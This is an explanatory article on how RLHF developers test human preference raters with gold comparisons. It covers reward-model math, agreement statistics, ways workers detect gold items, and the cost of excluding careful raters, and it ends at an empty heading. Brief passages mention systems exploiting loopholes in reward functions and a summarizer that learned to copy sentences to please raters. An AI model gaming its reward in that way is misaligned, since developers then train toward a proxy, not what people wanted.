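# Testing human raters against gold-standard comparisons in RLHF, and the risks of excluding those who fail

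## How preference comparisons are collected and why raters are tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' output. A rater, also called an annotator, labeler or crowdworker, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Each of these tasks is a comparison. Developers collect thousands of comparisons and use them to steer the model towards the kind of response raters pick.

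Most raters are paid and work remotely, often through an outside vendor, so a developer cannot see whether they have read the responses. Many developers therefore test raters on gold comparisons, which have answers fixed in advance, and retrain or drop raters who disagree with those answers too often. The test is intended to catch people who click at random, but it can also catch people who read both responses carefully and disagreed with the gold answer. Dropping those people loses some of the preferences that RLHF is meant to collect.

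Developers ask people to compare responses because nobody knows how to write down what a good response is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that turns behaviour into a score, and the system learns to raise the score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how systems find loopholes in a carelessly written rule and score highly while missing its purpose. It traces the alternative, working out the objective from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, to two papers that proposed it independently in 2011. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one main reason comparisons work so well is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one.

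### From a prompt to a trained model

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two preference datasets. One of them, MultiPref, includes the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other leaves the choice to the wearer's taste in 53.

In a typical project, the developer samples both responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and comparisons of another model's text are less useful for training. The rater sees the two responses side by side and marks a choice, often on a graded scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that allows no tie. Developers usually reduce the rating to "A" or "B" before training. If several raters judged the same pair, developers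 usually keep the majority's choice.

A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict the choices. It takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, r. The standard link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the long necklace answer a score of 1.5 and the short one 0.5. The formula converts the difference of 1 into a probability of 0.73 that a rater picks the long answer. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores would not change it.

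Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the response the rater chose. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the long answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the short one. The size of the correction to the scores is one minus the probability of the chosen response, so it is 0.27 for the long answer and 0.73 for the short one. The surprising label here produces a correction almost three times as large as the expected one, even if the rater chose it by mistake.

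The language model itself is trained last. It writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. Most systems also restrain this adjustment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) subtracted a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities drift from their starting values. Without it, their model produced strings of repeated cheerful words. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that these methods still train on human preference data, so they also depend on raters.

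### Where developers still use human comparisons

Besides RLHF, the later stages of training now use two cheaper sources of reward: programs that check the answer, and other language models acting as judges. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, explains that a program could check the answer to every prompt in its reinforcement learning data, so training needed no reward model and avoided the noise one would have brought. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats an AI judge's choices as a stand-in for human ones and warns that bias or overconfidence in the judge distorts the trained model's objective. Many systems keep some human supervision for that reason. Others collect no new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, used a reward model that someone else had already published for its RLHF stage.

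The largest developers still pay raters. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as the work it gets from crowd workers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. Lambert notes that nobody outside these companies knows how much of their preference data comes from humans. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) names safety training, personalization and evaluation as the areas where preference data remains central. Responses in these areas often contain nothing that a program can check.

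A common compromise is to have humans label a small set of selected comparisons and let an AI judge label the rest. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies this arrangement. The quality of the human labels is no less important when there are fewer of them. If they are meant to correct the AI judge, there is less to offset any errors they contain.

### Four reasons for an unexpected label

Say the developer expected the long necklace answer to win, and a rater chose the short one. There are at least four explanations.

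Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who gave 47 points out of 100 to a response that only repeated the prompt, and gave the same response 1 point another time. The rater probably did not read carefully the first time, and may have guessed, either from fatigue or to get paid without doing the work.

The rater may also have misread the instructions, though there is no sharp line between a misreading and an ambiguous instruction. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater can apply any of these readings consistently.

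The rater may have lacked the expertise to judge the responses. One prompt in Zhang and colleagues' collection asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a group of integers, and one response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics could easily mistake this for a correct answer.

Finally, the rater may have understood everything and preferred brevity. The comparison is then contested, because careful people with different tastes or values disagree about it.

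Each explanation calls for a different response. A developer would want to discard a guess, clarify the instructions after a misreading, and send a number theory question to someone who knows number theory. The rater who likes short answers has done the job properly, so the developer should keep that label.

How common is the fourth kind? Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs on which raters chose opposite responses, leaving out cases where everyone was near indifference. They found such disagreement in about 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs, each with four raters, and in 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. They then sorted samples of the disagreements by hand, allowing more than one cause for each:

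| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not rater error. The figures support taste being a large part of it, but they support the exact split less well, because the researchers assigned causes based on the text of each example. In that text, a disagreement caused by a rater guessing on a pair of very unequal length looks the same as one caused by a rater disliking long answers. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other on which causes applied (a kappa of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

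The four explanations do not cover everything. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a standard offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such an exchange gives a rater almost nothing to prefer, but the task required a number, so the inconsistency need not come from laziness. They call this a non-attitude, a survey-research term for an answer given by someone who holds no opinion, and report that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks.

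Researchers often divide disagreement between raters into two kinds. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for disagreement that comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, and "signal" for disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience. The distinction is sound in principle, but each label is a single letter, so it doesn't show which kind of disagreement it reflects.

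Collecting more labels on the same pair does not solve this either. If 60 of 100 raters read the necklace answers and all prefer the long one, while the other 40 guess, the count will on average be 80 to 20, because half the guessers also choose the long answer. The count would also be 80 to 20 if all 100 raters read carefully and 20 preferred the short answer. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same score difference to both groups, about 1.39, even though the 20 votes for the short answer are honest views in the second group and carry no information about preferences in the first. To tell the groups apart, a developer needs other evidence, such as each rater's answer to the same question on another day or their record on gold comparisons, where the developer already trusts an answer.

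### An early case: OpenAI and Scale AI in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI ran one of the first projects to apply RLHF to a pretrained language model, and they described their quality control in unusual detail. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found even basic agreement figures missing from the methods sections of most major RLHF papers.

The team trained GPT-2, a recent model at the time, to continue passages of fiction in a given style, such as positive and happy, and to summarize news articles or Reddit posts (the "TL;DR" task). Raters chose the best of four options instead of two, to get more information from each reading of the prompt. Training took about 5,000 comparisons for the style tasks and up to 60,000 for summarization.

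Scale AI supplied the raters under contract. OpenAI sent written instructions and about 100 example comparisons that the authors had labeled. Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers and collected benchmark items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into the work of its freelancers and filtered out those who did badly on them. Occasionally it also compared labels with a small set of gold answers from the authors.

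Afterwards the authors checked the result. Five different raters had answered each of a random 5% of the questions. The authors sampled 100 of these, had two of their own number answer each one, and computed how often two people picked the same option:

| Who is compared | Sentiment | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
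| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

(The paper's main text attaches the figures 38% and 46% to authors and labelers; the detailed table in its appendix gives them for pairs of labelers.)

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the labelers did much better than chance, though much worse than the authors. The last row matters most for testing raters, because the two authors had designed the task, cared about the outcome and were trying to be consistent, yet still disagreed on nearly four questions in ten. If one author's choices had been the answer key for ordinary comparisons, the other would have scored about 62%. Scale's benchmark avoided this problem by using only items on which trusted labelers agreed, but this leaves out close calls between similar outputs, which made up a large part of the training data.

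On summaries, labelers agreed with one another somewhat more than they agreed with the researchers, though the difference could be due to chance. The finished models are better evidence that the two groups wanted different things. The summarizer trained on 60,000 labels mostly copied its source, with whole copied sentences making up 71% of its output on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news, but they slightly preferred a crude baseline that repeats the first three sentences. Their instructions had told them to penalize inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate, and a rater can check for copying quickly. The researchers suspected that some raters did little more than check for copying, and admitted that they had failed to detect this.

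This is the background to their warning that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of raters who trained it. A high score then shows that the model has learned what these raters reward, but not whether they reward what the developer wanted. Training also pushes the model towards any quirk in how they work. A benchmark built from the agreement of trusted labelers has the same weakness if those labelers take the same shortcut.

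The team at first collected labels continuously while the model trained, which made the problem worse. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model could already have been trained on some of that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect data in batches in future, which leaves time to check raters before training on their labels.

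## How gold comparisons are made and placed among ordinary tasks

In OpenAI's 2019 project, some of the answers used to test raters were ones that several trusted labelers had agreed on, and others came from the researchers themselves. Later projects have added more sources. Using any of them requires an assumption about whose judgment is correct, which matters because a rater who disagrees with the answer key is counted as wrong.

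### Where the answers come from

In the simplest method, researchers label the items themselves. For *Llama 2* (2023), members of Meta's team answered 31 questions on grading and ranking responses, and candidates passed if they matched the team's preferences on more than 26. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the research team also supplied the answer key for the entry test, and later rechecked at least a tenth of every finished batch.

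This method treats raters as stand-ins for the researchers, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls the extension model. The paper finds this view stated openly by the team behind InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study." Under this model, a rater who departs from the answer key has made a mistake by definition. But if raters are there to report what other people want, the departure may be what the developer is paying for. The *Safe RLHF* team warned that aiming for absolute agreement could add the researchers' own biases to the data, and required two of its members to approve the rejection of any batch.

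An answer key set by several people depends less on one person's taste. For *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) needed raters to compare their model with others. They took 200 prompts from Reddit and Stack Exchange, generated two responses to each, and had four of their own researchers choose the first response, the second, or neither. For a screening test, they picked ten comparisons in which all four researchers preferred the same response and the choice was not obvious at a glance. They excluded responses containing random words, for example, so that applicants would have to read both texts.

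Applicants also had to explain each choice in writing. The team removed those who disagreed with the panel too often or whose reasons made no sense, and kept 29 people out of 1,000.

Four people can agree unanimously on a comparison that has no clear answer. If 70% of careful people prefer the first response, four people drawn at random will all choose it with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. The panel would accept about a quarter of such comparisons as gold, and three in ten careful applicants would be marked wrong on each. Colleagues probably share more tastes than strangers do, so a panel of four colleagues would accept even more of these comparisons.

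A panel can also send its disagreements to someone more senior. In *OSReward* (2026), which judges recordings of AI agents operating a computer, three graduate students labeled each recording independently and wrote down their reasoning. When they disagreed, experienced researchers read the reasons and decided. The whole effort took about 800 hours. Adjudication keeps hard items that a unanimity rule would throw away, but it assumes there is a right answer that an expert can find. That is reasonable when the question is whether an agent completed its task, but less so when it is a matter of preference, such as whether a long necklace answer is better than a short one, where the expert's decision is only another vote.

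Finally, a developer can write the item so that it has one correct answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset whose raters were told to rely solely on their own opinions, so an answer key based on anyone else's preferences would have contradicted the instructions. Each attention test instead had only one response that addressed the prompt. When the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, one response was an essay and the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. People with very different values can pass such a test, but it is so easy that someone who skims every response would probably pass too.

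### Selecting gold comparisons by a reward model's certainty

Panels and experts are expensive. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use an existing reward model to find candidates among comparisons that nobody has labeled yet:

1. The reward model scores both responses in every comparison.
2. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into P, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first response.
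3. Each comparison s receives a certainty score, c(s) = |P − 1/2|. It is 0 when the model cannot separate the responses and approaches 1/2 when the model is sure.
4. The developer keeps the comparisons with the highest certainty, from a few tens up to about a hundred.
5. Human experts go through the candidates and make the final selection.

The necklace comparison, with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, has P = 0.73 and c(s) = 0.23. A difference of 3 between the scores would raise c(s) to 0.45.

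The reason for preferring certain items is easiest to see with a simple model of a rater, one of those that Liu and colleagues use. Suppose the rater judges a share η of the tasks with care and guesses on the rest. On a particular item, suppose a share p of careful people choose the key's answer. The rater then matches the key with probability

ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

If careful people split evenly, p is 1/2 and the rater matches the key half the time whatever η is, so the item gives no information about care. If p is 0.99, a fully careful rater matches the key 99% of the time, while a guesser matches it 50% of the time. The factor multiplying η is p − 1/2, and c(s) is the reward model's estimate of its size.

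Liu and colleagues also require gold comparisons to look like ordinary ones. Otherwise raters can spot them, answer only those carefully, and guess on the rest. Drawing gold comparisons from the developer's own pool of tasks makes it easier to match them to the ordinary ones.

To check whether high certainty identifies comparisons with clear answers, the team used the Skywork reward model to predict the recorded choices in six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, it predicted more than 90% of the choices correctly among the most certain tenth of comparisons. Its accuracy was substantially lower over the full datasets, and two smaller reward models showed a similar pattern.

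However, the team had already removed the hardest cases from some of the data. They dropped ties from one dataset, and in another they kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, counting the safe one as preferred. The labels in a third dataset came from GPT-4, not people. If the reward model's accuracy were just above 90%, its answers would also differ from the recorded choice in almost one comparison in ten. Some of those recorded choices may be wrong, but where the reward model is wrong, an unchecked answer key would penalize the raters who were right. The experts in step 5 are meant to catch such errors.

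The method also treats a reward model's confidence as a sign that people agree. That confidence likely reflects agreement among the people whose labels trained the model. If they shared an unusual taste, the model could be highly confident in an answer that other careful people would reject.

### Hidden gold comparisons against instructed checks

Survey researchers often use a cruder test, the instructed check, which tells people what to answer, as in "Please select the first option." Passing it does not depend on a person's preferences, so it cannot penalize unusual tastes, but it is easy to recognize as a test.

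Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid research participants. Each of 90 raters judged nine pairs of responses, choosing the safer one. Two of the nine were checks, and raters earned a bonus of half their base pay if they got both right. For 45 raters these were hidden gold comparisons chosen by reward-model certainty. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence naming the response to select. The team then measured accuracy on the other seven pairs:

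| Type of check | Raters who passed both | Raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The team concluded that hidden gold comparisons are better at identifying good raters. This is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. With seven pairs per rater, each answer counts for 14 points, so the larger gap is less than one answer per person. The conclusion depends on the 4.1-point difference between the two gaps. If answers vary independently, that difference has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many raters passed or failed.

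The instructed checks were also flawed because the team chose the requested response at random, so the added sentence could point to the unsafe one. One prompt asked how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad, and the added sentence told raters to select the response that explained how. A rater who followed the main instructions and chose the safer response, a refusal, failed the check. Any careful raters who failed this way would have narrowed the gap for instructed checks.

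With only two items per person, someone who guesses will get both right one time in four, while a careful person who gets 95% of clear items right will miss at least one about one time in ten. Liu and colleagues recommend a gold set of tens of items.

The seven ordinary pairs were also clearer than typical ones. To mark answers reliably, the team kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 0.9. The experiment can therefore suggest that people who fail on clear comparisons do worse on other clear comparisons, but it provides no evidence about how they do on close ones.

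### Entry exams, hidden items and feedback

A developer can test raters before they start, while they work, or both. Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) did both in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, which did not involve preferences. Raters marked which meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "bark", appeared in generated images. Applicants first did five training tasks with known answers, and 6,477 of the 7,765 who started got at least three right. Of the 5,297 people who then finished a 21-item exam, 1,138 got at least 18 right and could begin paid work.

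After that, each new task had a 10% chance of being a hidden gold item, and the project disqualified 455 raters for answering these items incorrectly. An exam can show that someone understands the task, but people have a strong reason to concentrate during an exam. Hidden items test how well they work during ordinary tasks, including hundreds of tasks later.

The share of hidden items varies between projects. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) made 5% of the pairs in a video preference dataset hidden checks and discarded all data from any rater who failed them. At that rate, a rater who judges 200 pairs sees about ten checks. Before the main work, the raters had labeled trial batches of 200 pairs and discussed their disagreements, repeating this until their agreement stabilized. Such discussion clears up misread instructions, but it can also lead raters to abandon a minority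 preference before anyone has recorded it.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* placed its tests mainly among the initial training tasks, of which they made up 9.4%. During the main work, raters were asked to justify 28% of their choices in writing, and auditors looked for poor explanations, copied text and signs of AI use. These audits check whether raters are taking care without requiring them to make any particular choice.

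Some projects tell raters when they have made a mistake. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* studies gold items that come with feedback, in a task where workers locate objects in images. Testing workers both at the start and at regular intervals kept quality higher than either alone, and warnings and bonuses improved it further. Feedback in that task corrects errors, because an object in a photograph has a definite location. In a preference comparison, feedback shows the rater which response the screeners like, and a rater who wants to keep the job may start choosing to match. Gold accuracy would then rise even if the labels reflected the rater's own preferences less accurately.

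### How raters can recognize gold items

Gold items work only while raters can't tell them from ordinary tasks. In *All That Glitters is Gold*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) write that a good gold set has unambiguous answers, spread evenly over the available options, and uses items that resemble the others and that raters rarely see twice. It should also be small, because experts charge for writing the answers and the time raters spend on gold items produces no new labels. Keeping the set small conflicts with the other requirements, because a small set has to serve many raters and its items therefore appear far more often than ordinary tasks.

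Under the default settings of Crowdflower, a popular crowdsourcing platform at the time, workers could see each gold item far more often than each ordinary task. Each worker began with a quiz of ten gold items and then received pages with nine ordinary tasks and one gold item. In a job with 2,000 ordinary tasks and 100 gold items, 50 workers who had each taken the quiz and finished one page would together have seen the average gold item 5.5 times and the average ordinary task about 0.2 times.

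Workers can see these totals only by pooling their records. Checco and colleagues designed a browser plug-in that computes a fingerprint of each task and sends it to a shared server. The server groups matching or nearly matching fingerprints, counts them, and flags the tasks that appear unusually often. It works without the answers or the workers' identities. Because it also matches near-copies, slightly rewording a gold item does little to hide it.

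They simulated the attack on the records of a real job with 76,183 judgments, in which 4.3% of the items were gold. They assumed that every worker used the plug-in, answered the flagged items as before and guessed on the rest. Once the server had collected enough data, workers saved about half their time. Their accuracy on the gold items fell by about 4% but stayed, on average, above the 70% the platform required. On another job, with fewer gold items or repeat judgments, workers could finish in a fifth of the time.

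The simulation shows that the attack is possible, but not that workers would use it this way. A later study by Checco, Bates and Demartini, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, found that workers who had the tool spent more time on flagged items without neglecting the others, and that the overall quality of their work rose.

The conditions for the attack still exist. Kaskov and colleagues had about 2,000 hidden gold images, which raters judged 57,822 times, or about 29 times per image, while ordinary images received only three to nine judgments each. The simplest defence is a larger gold set, but Checco and colleagues estimated that raising the gold share of a job from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to its cost. Using a reward model to select candidate gold items should reduce that cost, since experts would only have to review them. Blocking people who answer suspiciously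 fast is cheaper, but it also blocks honest raters who work quickly.

### Clear answers leave out contested comparisons

Every method of making a key favours items with a clear answer because, by the formula for η, an item on which careful people split evenly cannot distinguish them from guessers. But *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference data often has no correct labels. A gold set therefore leaves out many of the close and contested comparisons that raters see in their real work.

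*BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether language models know when to apply a user's stored preferences, kept only cases on which three annotators agreed. The cases it dropped included unusual formatting styles in formal messages, which some annotators found easier to read and others found inappropriate. Dropping them is sensible for a benchmark, because a model's error would otherwise be hard to interpret. But raters of preference data often disagree about format too, and a gold set that required MultiPref's raters to agree would exclude the 39% of pairs that split them.

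Liu and colleagues give an example of a comparison they would leave out of a gold set. The prompt is "What is the history of the bed?", and both responses go from simple ancient platforms through canopy beds to modern mattresses in one long paragraph. A rater's choice between them is weak evidence of how carefully they read, but it still goes into the training data with the same weight as any other choice.

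Adding such comparisons to the gold set would make it more like the real work, but the key would then record the screeners' tastes.

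## Estimating a rater's accuracy from a limited number of checks

A rater who judges 200 pairs may see only about ten gold comparisons. Gold accuracy is the share of these on which the rater's answer matches the key, so eight matches out of ten is 80%. The developer wants to know how often the rater would match the key over a much longer run, and ten answers leave that quite uncertain.

### The margin of error

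Suppose a rater matches the key with the same probability a on every gold comparison, independently of the others. The number of matches in n checks then follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of gold accuracy is

√(a(1 − a) / n)

With a = 0.8 and n = 10, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed score, so a score of 80% gives an interval from 55% to an impossible 105%. For a rater who gets all ten right, the same method gives an interval of zero width, even though ten answers still leave uncertainty about the rater's accuracy. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on measuring the accuracy of language models, found that these intervals are unreliable in small samples and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The Wilson interval contains the values of a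 that are reasonably compatible with the observed count, and it never exceeds 100%.

| Matches with the key | Gold accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

The first interval includes 50%, the expected score of someone who guesses every time. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many checks. Estimating a score near 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 checks.

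Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, observe that most projects inspect fairly small samples and give no statistical reason for the sample size. They describe how to calculate the size from the widest confidence interval a project can tolerate. For projects that only need to accept or reject the work, they propose acceptance sampling, a method from industrial quality control in which an inspector checks a set number of labels and accepts the batch if the errors stay under a limit. In their tests, acceptance sampling cut the number of inspected labels by up to half, with the same statistical guarantees.

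### Chance agreement and ties

Since a guesser gets half of all two-way comparisons right, 80% is less impressive than it sounds. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, defines as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement between the rater and the key. P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. If the key's answer is the first response on exactly half of the items, P_e is 0.5 however often the rater chooses it, and kappa simplifies to 2P_o − 1. A gold accuracy of 80% then gives a kappa of 0.6, and a guesser scores 0 on average.

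Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one side is correct much more often than the other. Suppose the first response is correct in 90 of 100 gold comparisons. A rater who always clicks the first response gets 90% without reading anything, but P_e is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. Kappa is undefined, however, if the rater and the key both use only one answer. This happened between two annotators in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use stored preferences. Both gave the same answer in all 400 judgments of whether a preference was still valid, so P_e was 1. Their perfect agreement was no evidence that they would agree on cases where the other answer was correct. A developer can avoid both problems by balancing the order of the responses, so that each side is correct about half the time.

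The developer also has to decide how to score ties. Suppose a rater matches the key on 60 of 100 gold comparisons, contradicts it on 15 and marks 25 as ties. Gold accuracy is 80% if the developer drops the ties, 60% if they count as errors and 72.5% if they earn half credit. Dropping ties lets raters protect their scores by marking "tie" whenever a choice takes effort. Counting ties as errors is reasonable when the answer is obvious but unfair when the comparison is close.

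In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI left out every comparison on which either rater was indifferent. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and among the five whose labels the study kept, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two raters both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

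The study excluded the sixth person because their agreement with the others (0.49) was lower than the others' agreement among themselves (0.56). Someone in a group of six always has the lowest agreement, and a seven-point gap on 120 pairs is weak evidence of carelessness. That person could have produced the gap just by using the tie option more or less often than the rest.

### The ceiling set by the screeners' own disagreement

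A rater's score also depends on how consistent the gold-standard answers are. Stiennon's team trained models to summarize Reddit posts, following up the 2019 project in which labelers and researchers had wanted different things. The team gave labelers feedback on practice comparisons, kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough, and measured agreement throughout the project.

| Who is compared | Agreement rate |
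|---|---|
| Labelers with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| Researchers with each other, hardest pairs | about 65% |
| Researchers with each other, easiest pairs | about 80% |
| Researchers with each other, after discussing the pair | about 95% |

The first two rows cover the same kind of comparison, between two summaries from one model. As in the 2019 project, researchers would have done poorly if tested against a colleague's answers, here matching about 73% of them. A developer who expected 90% from raters would be asking for more than the researchers screening them could achieve. The labelers scored four points higher, but this doesn't show that they were better judges, because the difference is smaller than its standard error and the project had selected and trained them to agree with the researchers.

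The hardest pairs consisted of two summaries sampled from the same reinforcement-learning model, and the easiest consisted of a model's summary and a human-written one. As a model improves, developers collect more of the hard comparisons, so a rater's agreement with the screeners can fall even if the rater's effort stays the same.

The screeners' agreement rate is a ceiling only for a rater who judges like a typical screener. A rater who always picked the response most researchers prefer would score higher, because individual researchers sometimes disagree with the majority. If each researcher sides with the majority with probability q, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.73 when q is 0.84. A rater who always matched the majority could therefore score up to 84% against one researcher's key. The limit is lower if some pairs are harder than others. James also relays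 a warning against treating agreement between people as a hard limit on a model's performance.

Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The answer key should likewise be less noisy when several screeners vote on each item than when one screener decides alone.

Experts in other fields do no better. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.41, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. A rater assigned mostly arts questions would therefore look less accurate than an equally careful rater assigned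 mostly legal ones.

The researchers reached the 95% figure after discussion, so it is a poor standard for a rater who took no part in it and doesn't know what they settled. High agreement is evidence of what James calls reliability, meaning that people apply a scheme consistently, but not of validity, meaning that the scheme measures what it should.

### Separating effort from unclear comparisons

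If a rater agrees with an expert 70% of the time, the disagreements could come from half-hearted work or close calls. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes both causes in one model. All four authors also worked on the method of picking gold comparisons by a reward model's certainty. As before, η is the rater's commitment, the share of tasks they judge with care.

For one comparison, let p be the probability that a careful rater picks the first response, and p_e the probability that the expert does. A rater with commitment η picks it with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). The rater and the expert agree if both pick the first response or both pick the second. If they choose independently, the probability of that is

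1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2)

Now let c = 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2). The probability becomes (1 + cη)/2, and averaged over all the comparisons in the check it is

expected agreement = (1 + c̄η)/2

c measures how clear the comparison is and how much the two people agree about it. It is 0.81 if both would pick the first response 95% of the time, and 0.16 if both would pick it 70% of the time. It is 0 if either person would pick each response half the time.

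Rearranging gives an estimate of commitment from the observed agreement Ā:

η ≈ (2Ā − 1) / c̄

The numerator is kappa when the key is balanced, so the chance-corrected score estimates the product c̄η. To recover η, a developer needs a separate estimate of c̄, which the screeners can provide. If the OpenAI researchers judged every pair with care, η was 1 for them, and their 73% agreement implies c̄ = 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46.

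Suppose a developer wants to tell a rater who is always careful from one who guesses on a fifth of the tasks. Call their expected scores a₁ and a₀. For a 5% chance of error in each direction, the number of checks is approximately

n = 1.645² × (√(a₁(1 − a₁)) + √(a₀(1 − a₀)))² / (a₁ − a₀)²

| | Ordinary comparisons, c̄ = 0.46 | Clear comparisons, c̄ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a rater with η = 1 | 73% | 95% |
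| Score of a rater with η = 0.8 | 68.4% | 86% |
| Checks needed to tell them apart | about 1,050 | about 110 |

Clear comparisons roughly double the gap between the two raters' scores, which alone cuts the number of checks needed to about a quarter. Scores near 100% also vary less from sample to sample, which accounts for the rest of the reduction. These two effects are the statistical case for choosing gold items by a reward model's certainty. Even so, 110 checks is more than ten times as many as the rater with 200 pairs would see.

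Liu and colleagues estimated how many items an expert would have to inspect to distinguish a fully committed rater from a less committed one. They used four real preference datasets and estimated the preference probability for each pair, using reward models for two datasets, human ratings for one and GPT-4's ratings for the other. They then calculated the smallest error that any test could achieve. For PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the expert would need roughly 100 to 500 items per rater to reduce the combined error to what they consider a reasonable level. Far fewer items were enough for Skywork, where most preferences are clear.

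These figures are a best case because the calculation assumes that the inspector knows the true preference probability of every pair, which no real inspector does, and that the better rater's commitment is a perfect 1. A plain count of matches needs more items, which is partly why the example above requires 1,050. But errors in the estimated probabilities could also make the data look harder to check than it is, since a weak reward model may give probabilities near 0.5 for pairs on which people agree.

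The authors conclude that checking by experts is impractical. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week and an expert has to redo several hundred of them, the company might as well have the expert produce the data. This argument is convincing when experts re-label each rater's own work. It applies less to gold comparisons, because one answer key can serve hundreds of raters. The drawbacks are then the time raters spend on the gold items and the risk that they come to recognize them.

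The model also assumes that raters guess equally often on every kind of task. A rater who reads short, easy pairs but guesses on long, difficult ones will be more accurate on a gold set of clear comparisons than on the rest of the job, however many gold items there are.

### When a careful rater scores low

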